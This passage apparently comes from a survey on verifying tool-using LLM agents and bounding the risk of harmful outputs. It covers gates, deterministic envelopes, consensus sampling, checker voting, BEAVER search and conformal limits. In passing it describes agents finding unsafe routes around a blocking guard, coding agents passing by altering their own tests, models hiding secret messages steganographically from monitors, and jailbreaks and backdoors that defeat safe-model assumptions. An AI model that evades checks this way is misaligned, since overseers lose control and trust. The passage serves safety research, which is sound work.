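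*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied temporal rules to recorded runs from existing security benchmarks. It concluded that the value of such rules depends as much on what the record contains as on what the rule language can express. If the record doesn't show where a piece of data came from, no rule can test its origin. General-purpose rules can also produce many false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) reports that 29.3% of harmless runs triggered the first paper's general-purpose rules.

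*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows what can happen when both the rule and the facts are weak. Im ran 2,160 simulated conversations on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with the older models GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Without gates, the agent changed the database in 11.1% of conversations although the task called for no change. Nearly all of these errors were in the airline domain, where the rate was 19.3%, compared with 0.8% in retail.

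Im then added gates that used a language model instead of a logical rule to review each proposed change. In the first version, the software recorded an objection but let the change proceed. In the second, the agent had up to two chances to correct the request, and then the last draft went through anyway. Only the third version blocked a change that still failed. None of the three significantly reduced the number of forbidden changes.

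Im traced individual conversations and found that the evidence summary given to the reviewing model omitted the order's status and whether the customer had logged in, so the gates rejected valid requests. This doesn't fully explain why forbidden changes still got through, although the first two versions could not have stopped a determined agent anyway. AGENT-C avoids both problems by taking its facts from the tools and never running a call that fails its checks.

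An agent may also respond to a blocked action by looking for another way to do the same thing. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment on τ-bench in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this loss the "verifier tax" and note that the evidence for it comes from a single study. The AGENT-C results don't contradict this finding. In those tests, the rules that the software enforced also defined what counted as a violation, so the tests were unlikely to detect an unsafe route that the rules had missed.

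### Where the check should sit

Srinivasan divides the stochastic-deterministic boundary, the point where a model's proposal becomes an action, into four parts. A proposer suggests an action, a verifier tests it, a commit step carries it out, and a reject signal reports a refusal. In AGENT-C, these are the model, the solver, the tool and the error message. Treating the commit step separately highlights the gap between approval and action, during which an order can change. It also helps locate the fault in Im's weaker gates, where a rejection didn't always prevent the commit.

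These four parts describe a single crossing but don't determine how many crossings a process needs. An agent that writes software may make hundreds of small edits before it has anything worth testing. A check after each edit would reject half-finished work, while a check at the end might come after the agent had changed a live system.

Mandl and colleagues call the region in which a process may vary freely a Deterministic Envelope. It starts from an accepted state, can contain as many model and tool calls as the agent needs, and ends with an exit check. The accepted result becomes a checkpoint for the next stretch of work. If that stretch fails, the agent can restart from the checkpoint without repeating earlier work.

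The exit conditions are fixed in advance and apply to the process-relevant properties, which are those that later steps use. Choosing these properties takes judgement, because checking too few misses important differences between results, while checking too many treats harmless differences as if they mattered and takes away the freedom that the design is meant to preserve for the agent.

Mandl and colleagues illustrate the method with a coding agent that has to add a check on IBANs (international bank account numbers) to a payment service. The requirement is that the service reject an invalid number with a particular error code. The result must meet seven conditions:

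- The service rejects invalid numbers with the right code.
- All the existing tests still pass.
- The program uses no new outside software except from an approved list.
- The public interface stays the same.
- A security scan finds no new problem of medium or higher severity.
- All changes are inside the payments folder.
- The tests for the new requirement are unchanged.

The last condition prevents the agent from passing by changing the checks themselves. For the same reason, the agent should not be allowed to edit the tests or the approved list. Most of the other conditions are already routine in software companies, so the developer has to write little specifically for this task.

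Three runs start from the same accepted version of the program. In the first, the agent writes the validation itself and its code meets all seven conditions, so that version becomes the new checkpoint. In the second, the agent uses an outside library that isn't on the approved list, so the exit check rejects the code even if it works. In the third, the agent writes code with a different structure from the first. This code also meets every condition and has the same process-relevant properties, so the two versions are interchangeable for the rest of the process. They could still differ in behaviour that nobody specified, such as whether the service accepts lowercase letters.

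An exit check works only if the agent's earlier actions are still provisional. Within one database, software can group changes into a transaction and cancel them all if the check fails. Outside services rarely allow this. A company can sometimes compensate for an action, for example by refunding a payment, but it can't take back an email that a customer has read. Mandl and colleagues therefore place a check before any action that the company can't adequately reverse, even in the middle of a task. They also consider how easy the result is to check.

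| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversible** | Let the agent work freely, then accept the result automatically | Accept the result, then review a sample or check it later |
| **Irreversible** | Allow little freedom and apply a strict check before the action | Require human approval, or don't use a model at run time |

The last option includes systems like Compiled AI, which use the model only to write a program in advance.

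Current coding tools check an agent's actions at different points. According to Mandl and colleagues' October 2026 comparison, Anthropic's Claude Code intercepts individual actions and can also run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can affect. OpenAI's Codex relies on a sandbox and requires approval for the agent to act outside it. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on a separate copy of the code and can't merge its own changes, so the main check comes when someone reviews the finished work. Isolation lets the agent do more between checks, but it can't protect anything outside the isolated area.

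The approach is a design proposal that Mandl and colleagues have not tested. They recommend letting an agent stop and ask for help if it can't meet the conditions, because one that has to produce a result is more likely to guess. A small pilot by Afoud and Wu (2026), *VReAct*, gives some idea of the difference this could make. With an 8-billion-parameter model, two versions of an agent that had no outside checks answered none of ten questions that required several searches, and every run continued until it hit a limit. A version with checks answered eight and abstained on the other two.

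The pilot provides only weak evidence. It consisted of 47 runs on only five questions, and the agents searched for information but took no consequential actions. Afoud and Wu also introduced the checks together with other controls on the agent's loop, so either could have caused the improvement.

### Do constraints make agents more consistent?

An agent that reaches an acceptable result by a different route each time is harder to audit than one that follows a set procedure. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured this variation by giving six models 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and sending an email. Each model attempted each task ten times at a temperature of 1, making 1,140 runs in total. The tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the models.

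Yagubyan scored the similarity of two runs by counting how many tool names one would have to add, remove or replace to turn one sequence into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. If one run searches and then sends an email, while another searches twice before sending it, the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The average was 0.87 for tool names and 0.69 on a similar score for arguments, so agents chose tools more consistently than arguments. Part of that gap comes from the method, because two runs that use different tools at the same step usually score zero for their arguments too.

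Agents succeeded in 90% of runs for the model-task combinations with the most consistent tool sequences, and in 61% for the less consistent ones. Variation in the arguments had no detectable relationship with success, but a check still needs to examine them. Many differences were harmless, such as the wording of a search, but the PayPal refund call was correct except for one argument. The result also doesn't show that forcing a fixed sequence would improve success, since a difficult or vague task could cause both varied sequences and failure.

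Yagubyan recommends comparing the first two calls of each run with a reference run, because 60% of the divergences began there. But many of the tasks needed only two or three calls, which left few later steps where runs could diverge. In a long task, this check might miss most divergences. The models tested are also old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, Dhage (2026) tested whether constraints reduce the variation. Two open-weight models each performed two tasks 100 times under each set of conditions. One task was to calculate expected losses on 12 loans, four of which had invalid data. The other was to classify ten clauses of a contract by keyword.

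The first set of constraints fixed the order of four stages, allowed one tool at each stage, checked the form of each tool's output, and limited retries. Dhage then added a check on the agent's plan. Before using any tool, the model had to list the stages and tools in a fixed JSON format, and the software rejected any plan that didn't match the permitted sequence. The table shows the share of runs whose complete record exactly matched the most common one.

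| Task and model | No constraints | First constraints | With plan check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen-2.5-7B | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Contract, Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loans, Gemma-3-27B | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contract, Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 38% | 100% |

The first constraints improved reproducibility in one setting, reduced it in two, and made no significant difference in the fourth. The agents' tools, stages and outputs were already almost identical from run to run. The records differed mainly in the wording of the plan, which the model wrote freely before it started. The measure counted "load_document" and "Load Document" as different, so the lower scores didn't mean that the agents had begun to act less predictably.

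The paper's abstract says the plan check made all four settings fully reproducible, but the detailed results show this for only three. In the fourth, the model failed to call a required tool in two of the 100 runs.

Much of the improvement also comes from how the software recorded plans. Once a plan passed the check, the software stored a standard version instead of the model's own wording, so differences in wording never reached the record. Each stage also allowed only one tool, so presumably only one plan could pass. The experiment shows that a strict template can make the record of a fixed procedure uniform, but not how to make an agent consistent when the right procedure depends on what it finds along the way.

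The agents also had little room to become more accurate, since they already completed at least 97% of runs correctly without the plan check. With the full set of constraints, they used about 15 to 17% fewer tokens than with none. Qwen also ran 14 to 25% faster, but Gemma took 41 to 47% longer, possibly because it needed more attempts to produce a valid plan.

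## What can be guaranteed without a logical rule?

A solver can decide whether a refund goes to the original card, because the answer follows from facts in a database. Nobody has written a comparable rule for whether a message manipulates its reader or a summary misleads. Such a rule would have to be decidable, meaning a program could always work out a yes or no answer, and nobody knows how to write one for many kinds of harmful text.

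Inspecting the output may not help either, because a model can hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking image or text, a practice called steganography. Researchers have built steganographic schemes whose output no efficient test can distinguish from harmless output.

A developer without a logical rule can still try to limit the probability of harm. The developer shows that, say, at most one output in a thousand is harmful, rather than proving that no accepted output breaks a rule. In place of a rule, this limit relies on an assumption, such as that most of several models are safe or that future requests will resemble past ones. If the assumption is false, the limit may not hold.

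### Sampling where models agree

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use several models to check one another. The developer has *k* models and believes that at least *s* of them are safe, without knowing which ones. The software never looks for signs of harm in an output. It uses only the probability that each model gives to the whole output, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The procedure is as follows:

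1. The software picks one of the *k* models at random and draws a complete output from it.
2. It computes the probability that each of the *k* models gives to this output.
3. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the mean of the *s* lowest values divided by the mean of all *k*.
4. If it rejects the output, it returns to 1. After *R* rounds without an acceptance, it abstains.

Suppose a developer has three models and believes that two are safe. The models give one candidate output the probabilities 0.01, 0.008 and 0.0001. The two lowest values average 0.00405 and all three average about 0.00603, so the software accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the ratio of these averages, about 0.67. Another candidate has the probabilities 0.01, 0.000001 and 0.000001. Its ratio is 0.000001 / 0.003334, or about 0.0003, so the software almost always rejects it. Only one model was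 at all likely to write that output, and that model might be the unsafe one.

This can also discard the best answer if only one model is good enough to find it. Kalai and colleagues accept that loss because a model that differs from the others could be either exceptionally capable or malicious.

### Why the risk stays limited

A model's risk is its chance of producing an unsafe output. The system's risk is guaranteed to be at most *R* times the mean risk of the *s* safest models.

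The proof starts with a single round and a particular output *y*. The chance of drawing *y* is the mean of all *k* probabilities for it. Multiplying this by the acceptance ratio cancels that mean, so the chance of drawing *y* and accepting it is simply the mean of the *s* lowest probabilities. No other group of *s* models can have a lower mean for *y*, and this includes the *s* models that are safest overall. Adding up over all unsafe outputs, the chance that one round returns an unsafe output is at most the mean risk of those *s* models. Over *R* rounds, it is at most *R* times as large. If *U* is the set of unsafe outputs, *q* the system's probability and *p*₁ to *p*ₛ those of the safest models, then

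*q*(*U*) ≤ *R* × (*p*₁(*U*) + … + *p*ₛ(*U*)) / *s*

The inequality holds for every possible set of outputs, so nobody has to know what *U* contains. If two of three models each produce something unsafe once in a million outputs, a system with ten rounds does so at most once in 100,000, even if the third model always produces unsafe outputs.

The same argument limits how much secret information a malicious model can pass on. The model can only influence which of *R* outputs from the safe models the system returns, or make it abstain. A choice among these *R* + 1 options can carry at most log₂(*R* + 1) bits. With 15 rounds, each response leaks at most 4 bits, so a 67-bit secret would take at least 17 responses. The limit applies to each response, so leaks add up over a long conversation.

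### The price is abstention

How often the system abstains depends on how much the models agree. Let *Z* be the chance that a single round accepts an output. *Z* is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the mean of the *s* lowest probabilities the models assign to each output. The system abstains if all *R* rounds fail, which happens with probability (1 − *Z*)ᴿ.

Kalai and colleagues relate *Z* to the overlap between safe models, which is 1 if their distributions are identical and 0 if they never produce the same output. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, *Z* is at least 0.1. The system then abstains at most 35% of the time with ten rounds and at most 1% with 44. The extra rounds don't weaken the guarantee much here, because the system's risk also never exceeds 1 / *Z* times the mean risk of the safest models, and 1 / *Z* is at most ten.

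When overlap is tiny, this second limit helps little. The guarantee also counts an abstention as safe. A system that abstains 999 times in 1,000 could meet the guarantee even if the outputs it returns are up to 1,000 times as risky as those of the safe models. A user who keeps asking until the system answers would face that higher risk.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images as tokens, using 30 prompts such as "a lighthouse during a storm". Two of the three sources were the ordinary model. The third was the same model, altered to hide a made-up credit card number in each image, which a decoder could recover every time. Picking a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one across the 30 prompts. It abstained 37% of the time with one round, 23% with two, 10% with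 three and 0% with four.

This was an easy test, which Kalai and colleagues call a sanity check. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The unsafe source was easy to spot because it gave its own image a probability of 1 and every other image a probability of 0. Here *Z* is one half, so the formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, and the measured rates are consistent with these, allowing for chance. With only 30 prompts, finding no hidden numbers is also compatible with a true rate of up to 12%.

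A second experiment replaced the models with simple sources of random 64-bit strings, one of which hid a message of 1 to 16 bits in its strings. The method suppressed long messages far more than short ones. A random string contains any given one-bit message half the time, so even the safe sources often produced it. The guarantee is therefore weak when the safe sources are risky.

### When models rarely agree

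Two good language models may give very different probabilities to the same long text. One may use dashes more often where the other uses commas, and many such small differences can make the overlap between their output distributions exponentially small. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Vyas and colleagues that found very little overlap even between models trained in the same way. Overlap is larger for short, tightly specified outputs, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula.

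Kalai and colleagues suggest designing systems for overlap. Large models could write short hints, and a small model that the developer trusts not to hide messages would use them to write the answer. Another option is to aim for the small model's distribution conditional on a set of valid outputs, such as correct proofs of a theorem. Rejection sampling with a check produces this distribution, so the two approaches could work together. No experiment has tested either suggestion yet.

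The assumption about safe models can also fail, because jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, often work on many models at once. If all the models then give a harmful output a high probability, consensus sampling will accept it. To break the assumption with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than *k* − *s* models. The software also needs each model's probabilities for outputs that other models wrote, and providers of closed models often don't supply these.

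### A variant that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) introduces reliable consensus sampling, which removes abstention. The software keeps every rejected candidate. If all *R* rounds fail, it takes up to *s* candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each one, it adds up the *k* − *s* highest probabilities that the models gave it, then returns the candidate with the largest total. Malicious models therefore can't block a good output just by giving it a very low probability.

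Replacing abstention with a fallback changes the risk bound to *R* times the mean risk of the safe models, plus (1 − *Z*)ᴿ times the chance that the fallback returns something unsafe. The factor (1 − *Z*)ᴿ is the original method's abstention rate, which averaged 72% in the paper's main experiments, so the fallback would have handled most of those requests. The paper nonetheless treats the second term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially with *R*.

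The experiments simulated the unsafe models by altering the probabilities of safe ones. A response counted as safe if it came from a safe model, whatever it contained. The share of responses from unsafe models in the table was calculated by subtraction.

| Situation and method | From a safe model | From an unsafe model | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority, original | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
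| Unsafe minority, variant | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude, original | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| Unsafe models collude, variant | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

The variant is much more useful, and a larger share of its answers come from safe models. But it also returns about twice as many answers from unsafe models, because it answers requests on which the original abstains. When a harmful output is much worse than no output, the original is the better choice.

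The fallback can also favor a malicious model's output. With three models, two of them safe, and a limit of two rounds, the software may reject both candidates. It then picks the one with the highest probability under any model. If the malicious model assigns its own output a probability of 0.5, that output will beat an ordinary candidate whose highest probability is 0.01, although the original method would almost never have accepted the malicious model's output.

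### Voting and regenerating

Other models can also judge an output. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2024) proposed a loop in which several copies of one language model judge each output separately and vote on it. If enough of them approve, the system returns the output. Otherwise the generator starts again from the original prompt.

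This method uses randomness in the checkers as well as the generator. At temperature zero, all the checkers would normally give the same verdict, so extra votes would add nothing. With sampling, a majority vote will rarely miss a bad output, even if each checker detects it only 80% of the time.

Let *b* be the share of the generator's outputs that are bad. Let *P*_b and *P*_g be the chances that a bad or a good output gets enough votes. The share of returned outputs that are bad is then

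*b* *P*_b / (*b* *P*_b + (1 − *b*) *P*_g)

If each of *n* checkers approves a good output with probability *a*, independently of the others, and *m* approvals are enough, *P*_g is the chance of at least *m* successes in *n* trials:

*P*_g = Σ (*n* choose *i*) *a*ⁱ (1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for *i* from *m* to *n*

The same formula gives *P*_b with the approval rate for bad outputs.

Watts and Sokol published an expanded version in September 2026 with two tests. In one, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem, and a user then insisted on a wrong answer. In the other, an attacker tried to get a customer-service bot running on GPT-3.5 to reveal a password. The researchers measured approval rates by having 50 checkers judge each of 100 maths answers and 50 service replies. They then ran the loop with six checkers until it had accepted 1,000 outputs.

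| | Maths answer | Password |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs without checkers | 62% | 22% |
| Chance that a checker approves a good output | 72.9% | 95.3% |
| Chance that a checker approves a bad output | 20.6% | 18.4% |
| Predicted share of bad outputs after voting | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Prediction allowing each output its own approval rate | 17.2% | 4.2% |
| Measured share of bad outputs after voting | 15.6% | 3.2% |

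Voting removed most of the bad outputs, but in the maths test it cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked answer. Each test used a single prompt and an old model, so the figures are weak evidence about other tasks.

The tests also seem to have used a looser threshold than the four approvals out of six stated in the 2026 version. For four approvals, the formula predicts failure rates of 3.7% and 0.35%, but the published predictions match a threshold of three. In the 2024 version, four disapprovals led to rejection, so three approvals were enough. The 2026 version probably changed the definition without changing the experiment. A stricter vote might therefore have done much better than the table suggests.

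### Votes that are not independent

The simple formula assumes that checkers find all bad outputs equally convincing. Suppose instead that each checker approves nine out of ten bad outputs with probability 10%, and the tenth with probability 90%. The average approval rate is 18%. With 20 checkers and a threshold of 15, the simple formula predicts that fewer than one bad output in ten million will pass. In fact, about one in ten will, because the convincing ones nearly always get at least 15 approvals. Adding checkers doesn't help, since every new checker is likely to make the same mistake.

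Watts and Sokol's second prediction, which allows each sampled output its own approval rate, partly corrects for this. They also prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as spending on checkers rises, provided that the output with the highest approval rate among all possible outputs is safe. If that output is unsafe, a larger panel with a stricter threshold will eventually select it. They acknowledge that nobody can be sure this condition holds when there are so many possible outputs.

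They estimate that the failure rate could reach one in a trillion, at 109 times the cost of an unchecked output for maths and 160 times for the password. For the same reason, this is an extrapolation, based on 100 maths answers and 50 service replies. If 2% of replies contained an especially convincing error, a sample of 50 would miss it 36% of the time.

Using different models as checkers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models as judges and found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of two judges. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent votes, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation), gives 2.18. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole test would have been less than one.

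The reliability of unanimous answers also depends on the subject. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families answered questions directly. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, a set of competition-style maths problems, but only 77% of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A system that abstained unless all four agreed would still be wrong on almost a quarter of the science questions it answered.

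*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) attributes some false agreement on medical questions to errors in the training data, which can lead a model to give the same wrong answer eight times. As a remedy, the study confronts the model with evidence against its answer. Wrong unanimous answers changed in 14 to 27% of cases and correct ones in 3 to 6%. A changed answer is therefore a useful warning sign, but most of the wrong answers did not change.

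These shared errors also matter for consensus sampling. Its proof doesn't require the models to be independent, but people usually believe that enough of them are safe because they hope the models won't all fail in the same way.

### How likely is harm on one prompt?

A developer may want to know how often a model gives a harmful response to a particular prompt before deciding what checks the model needs. The simplest method is to sample many responses and count the harmful ones. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard way to turn this count into a range for the true probability. The range is valid for any number of samples and needs no approximation.

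If *n* samples contain no harmful response, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*). For 300 samples, the upper end is 1.2%. Showing that harm occurs less than once in a million responses would take about 3.7 million samples. The lower end stays at zero until a harmful response turns up, so the developer can't tell whether harm is rare or impossible.

*BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) replaces random sampling with a search of the model's possible outputs, arranged as a tree. Each branch adds one token, and the model supplies its probability. The method works for rules that an unfinished text can already break. For example, once a text contains a private email address, no later token can undo the leak, so the search can drop every continuation of that text.

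The search keeps a lower and an upper bound on the chance of obeying the rule. The lower bound is the total probability of the finished texts found so far that obey it. The upper bound adds the probability of the unfinished texts that haven't broken the rule yet. At each step, the search extends the most likely unfinished text.

Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 or C with 0.1, and C breaks the rule. The chance of obeying the rule is between 0 and 0.9. The software extends A and finds that the text ends there without breaking the rule 50% of the time, breaks it 20% of the time and continues 30% of the time. Multiplied by 0.6, these give probabilities of 0.3, 0.12 and 0.18. The lower bound rises to 0.3 and the upper bound falls to 0.3 + 0.18 + 0.3 = 0.78, where the last 0.3 is for B. The model therefore breaks the rule at least 22% of the time, and this bound is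 certain, so it needs no confidence level.

Suresh and colleagues ran the search on 12 open-weight models and four kinds of harm. They called a prompt risky if the search proved that at least 10% of responses would break the rule. For Qwen3-4B, 63% of the prompts about private email addresses and 44% of those about insecure code were risky, but none of those about stereotypes or toxic language were. A single safety score would not have shown this difference. The search took 9 to 19 seconds per prompt on average.

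The BEAVER paper also compares its method with a sampling method that had ten times the budget. Across six models, BEAVER identified 25% of the coding prompts as risky, compared with 8.8% for sampling. The two methods did equally well on private email addresses, where outputs had at most 16 tokens. The sampling method in this comparison had to prove its bound by adding up the probabilities of the distinct texts it had seen, which is slow. A developer who accepts 95% confidence can instead count the responses that break the rule. If 30 of 100 do, the Clopper-Pearson interval is 21% to 40%, which is enough to call the prompt risky.

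BEAVER needs the model's full token probabilities, and the outputs in the four main tests had at most 48 tokens. Longer texts have so many branches that the bounds may stay far apart. When they do, a low number of risky prompts can be misleading. For example, Llama-3.2-3B looked fairly safe, but the search nearly always used up its budget of 100 model runs before the bounds met. The result also depends on the program that detects violations. If a toxicity detector misses an insult, the bounds will be correct for the text it flags, but not necessarily for all toxic text.

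### Searching for very rare harm

Nazeri and colleagues also search the tree, but look for harmful responses that sampling would almost never find. They average the model's internal activity over 64 harmful example responses and over 64 harmless ones, and use the difference as a "harmful" direction. The search favours texts that are likely and whose internal activity points in that direction. Each harmful text it finds adds its probability to a lower bound on the model's probability of producing a harmful response. A poor direction makes the search slower but can't make the bound wrong, because the bound counts only harmful texts that the search has found.

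One test prompted Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted any output containing one of three chemical names as harmful. With a budget of 1,000 tokens at temperature 1, ordinary sampling produced no harmful outputs, which gave a 95% interval of 0 to 5.2% for their probability. The search proved that the probability was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. At temperature 0.2, this proven minimum fell to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹.

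In a similar test with the model Phi-4, the search found that the odd token "IAA" was always among the ten most likely tokens at one point, though its probability was low. After this token, the model listed ingredients. A developer could use such a finding to retrain the model or block that sequence of tokens.

The results are less helpful for deciding whether a model is safe enough. The true probability for Llama could be anywhere from 4 in 10 million to 5%. A lower bound can prove that a danger exists, but never that a model is safe. Some of the proven minimums are also too small to matter in practice, such as 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for Phi-4. A list of forbidden words may also flag a response that mentions a chemical only to warn about it.

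Neither search stops a harmful output. If software can recognise the harm quickly, a system can also reject the output at run time, and the bounds then mainly help to predict how many retries the system will need. The bounds are more useful when the judge is too slow or expensive to check every request, as a human moderator would be.

Both methods deal with one prompt at a time. Suresh and colleagues extended theirs by drawing 50 random attack texts from a defined collection and placing each before the same request. They used BEAVER to prove that 29 of the 50 resulting prompts were risky for Llama-3.2-3B. The Clopper-Pearson method gives 95% confidence that between 43% and 72% of all attacks in that collection are risky. The result doesn't extend to attacks from outside the collection.

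### Guarantees from calibration data

Conformal methods apply this kind of reasoning to a whole system. The developer runs the system on calibration requests, measures how it performs and uses the results to calculate a limit for future requests. The developer doesn't need to know how the model works. The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that the calibration and future requests, taken together, were equally likely to have arrived in any order.

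*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) combines such a limit with a way of correcting text during generation. The software divides the text into claims, roughly at the ends of sentences. After each claim, a language model trained to recognise unsafe content, called a guard model, scores the text so far. If the score is too bad, the software deletes the latest claim and samples another. If the replacements keep failing, it randomly perturbs the generating model's stored internal state so that the next claim is different.

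To calculate the limit, the developer averages the risk scores of the outputs for *N* calibration requests. Call this average *r*. The limit *u* is the value above *r* that solves

*r* ln(*r* / *u*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *r*) / (1 − *u*)) = ln(1 / *δ*) / *N*

where *δ* is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. Kang and colleagues also compute a second limit from the binomial distribution and use the lower of the two. With 500 requests, an average risk of 2% and *δ* = 5%, the result is about 3.8%. With 5,000 requests it is about 2.5%.

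The limit applies only to the average over requests, as the inequalities in the proof show, although the theorem's wording could suggest that it covers each request separately. A system with an average risk of 2% can still always fail on one request in fifty. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes a related result for conformal prediction in general: no method can give an exact guarantee for every kind of case without assumptions about the data.

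"Risk" here also means the guard model's score. If the guard fails to detect a kind of harm, the system won't remove it and the calibration won't count it. The problem is worse because the same guard steers generation, so the system favours outputs that the guard scores as harmless.

Kang and colleagues tested the system on two collections of harmful requests, with added text designed to defeat the models' safety training. The average risk stayed below the calculated limit in every setting, and their method had the lowest risk of the six they compared. Generating ten responses and choosing the safest took over 40 seconds per request, while their method took about 7, or under 5 when it stored intermediate results.

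They also claim to prove that, without the random disturbances, the method samples from the model's distribution conditional on passing the guard. The proof is mistaken, because deleting only the latest claim causes the same bias as masking tokens. In the earlier example, where texts that begin with A rarely end well, the software would keep A and redraw only what follows, so A would still begin 90% of outputs instead of 8%. The risk limit doesn't depend on this proof, because it comes from measuring the system's outputs.

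### When requests change

Attackers look for requests on which the system fails and share them, rather than drawing from the calibration set. Suppose the system above has an average risk of 2% on familiar requests and a calculated limit of 3.8%. If a new jailbreak that works 60% of the time then makes up a tenth of all requests, the average risk rises to 7.8%. This exceeds the limit because the limit was calculated, correctly, for a different set of requests.

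Kang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It also applies to *Conf-Guard* (2026), which uses conformal methods to decide when a model should stop responding in a conversation that may contain a jailbreak. Its guarantee held in tests, but new jailbreak techniques can make the data differ from the calibration set. Statistical methods can correct for some of these shifts, but *Conf-Guard* leaves them for future work.

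One such correction gives more weight to calibration requests that resemble the new ones. It fails if the model's behaviour changes but the requests don't, because it adjusts only for changes in the requests. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* describes an attack that leaves the questions unchanged and exploits a model's tendency to conform to the opinions of others.

Calibration works better where nobody is trying to defeat it and requests change slowly. *Unanimously Wrong* used a related method to decide which unanimous medical answers to return. With a target of at most 15% wrong, the system returned 55% of those answers, and 9% of the returned answers were wrong. Even under these conditions, the developer has to recalibrate when the model, the guard or the users change.

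### Assumptions, guarantees and costs

Consensus sampling and its variant are the only methods in the table that don't need anyone, or any program, to recognise harm.

| Method | What it assumes | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus sampling | At least *s* models are safe; overlap between them is needed for useful answers | Risk at most *R* times the mean of the *s* safest models | Up to *R* outputs, each scored by all *k* models; frequent abstention if overlap is low |
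| Reliable consensus sampling | A safe majority with enough overlap | The same limit plus a term for the fallback, which can be large | Similar computation; some unsafe answers in place of abstentions |
| Voting with regeneration | The most convincing output is safe; approval rates come from representative samples | Failure rate can fall exponentially with spending | Several checks per output; 6.6 times the basic cost in the maths test |
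| Counting samples | Independent samples and a reliable judge of harm | A range for one prompt, at a chosen confidence | About 3.7 million harmless samples to show a risk below one in a million |
| BEAVER | A detector that can recognise violations in unfinished text | Certain upper and lower bounds for one prompt | Access to token probabilities; 9 to 19 seconds per prompt for short outputs |
| Guided search for rare harm | The same kind of detector | A certain lower bound for one prompt, but no proof of safety | Access to the model's internal activity; about an hour per experiment on one GPU |
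| Conformal limit in C-SafeGen | Future requests resemble the calibration set; the guard's scores reflect real harm | A limit on the average score, at a chosen confidence | A calibration run, repeated after changes; a guard model during generation |

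## When do the checks fail?

Most of the guarantees described so far depend on a check that recognises bad outputs. Even if the check misses only a small fraction of them, a large share of the outputs it accepts can still be bad if the model proposes bad outputs often enough.

### How a good check can pass mostly bad outputs

Suppose a model generates 1,000 outputs, of which 800 are bad, and a check accepts every good output and 5% of the bad ones. It accepts 200 good outputs and 40 bad ones, so about 17% of the accepted outputs are bad. If 990 of the 1,000 outputs are bad, the same check accepts 10 good outputs and about 50 bad ones, so about 83% of the accepted outputs are bad.

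Let *b* be the share of the generator's proposals that are bad. Let *f* be the false acceptance rate, meaning the share of bad outputs that the check accepts, and let *t* be the share of good outputs that it accepts. A proposal is bad and passes with probability *b f*, and it is good and passes with probability (1 − *b*) *t*. The share of accepted outputs that are bad is therefore

*b f* / (*b f* + (1 − *b*) *t*)

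Watts and Sokol's voting formula is a special case, in which *f* is the chance that a bad output gets enough votes and *t* is the chance that a good one does. The table shows the result for three checks.

| Bad proposals | *f* = 5%, *t* = 100% | *f* = 1%, *t* = 100% | *f* = 5%, *t* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 80% | 16.7% | 3.8% | 28.6% |
| 99% | 83.2% | 49.7% | 90.8% |

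The check in the last column rejects half of the good outputs, so bad outputs make up a larger share of those it accepts. There are *b* / (1 − *b*) × *f* / *t* accepted bad outputs for each accepted good one, so a stricter check helps only if it reduces *f* by a larger factor than *t*. To keep bad outputs to 1% of those accepted, *f* must be about 400 times smaller than *t* if 80% of proposals are bad, and about 10,000 times smaller if 99% are.

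Retrying doesn't lower the share, because another draw from the same prompt has the same *b*, *f* and *t*. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the chance of returning a good output after up to *N* draws is

((1 − *b*) *t* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

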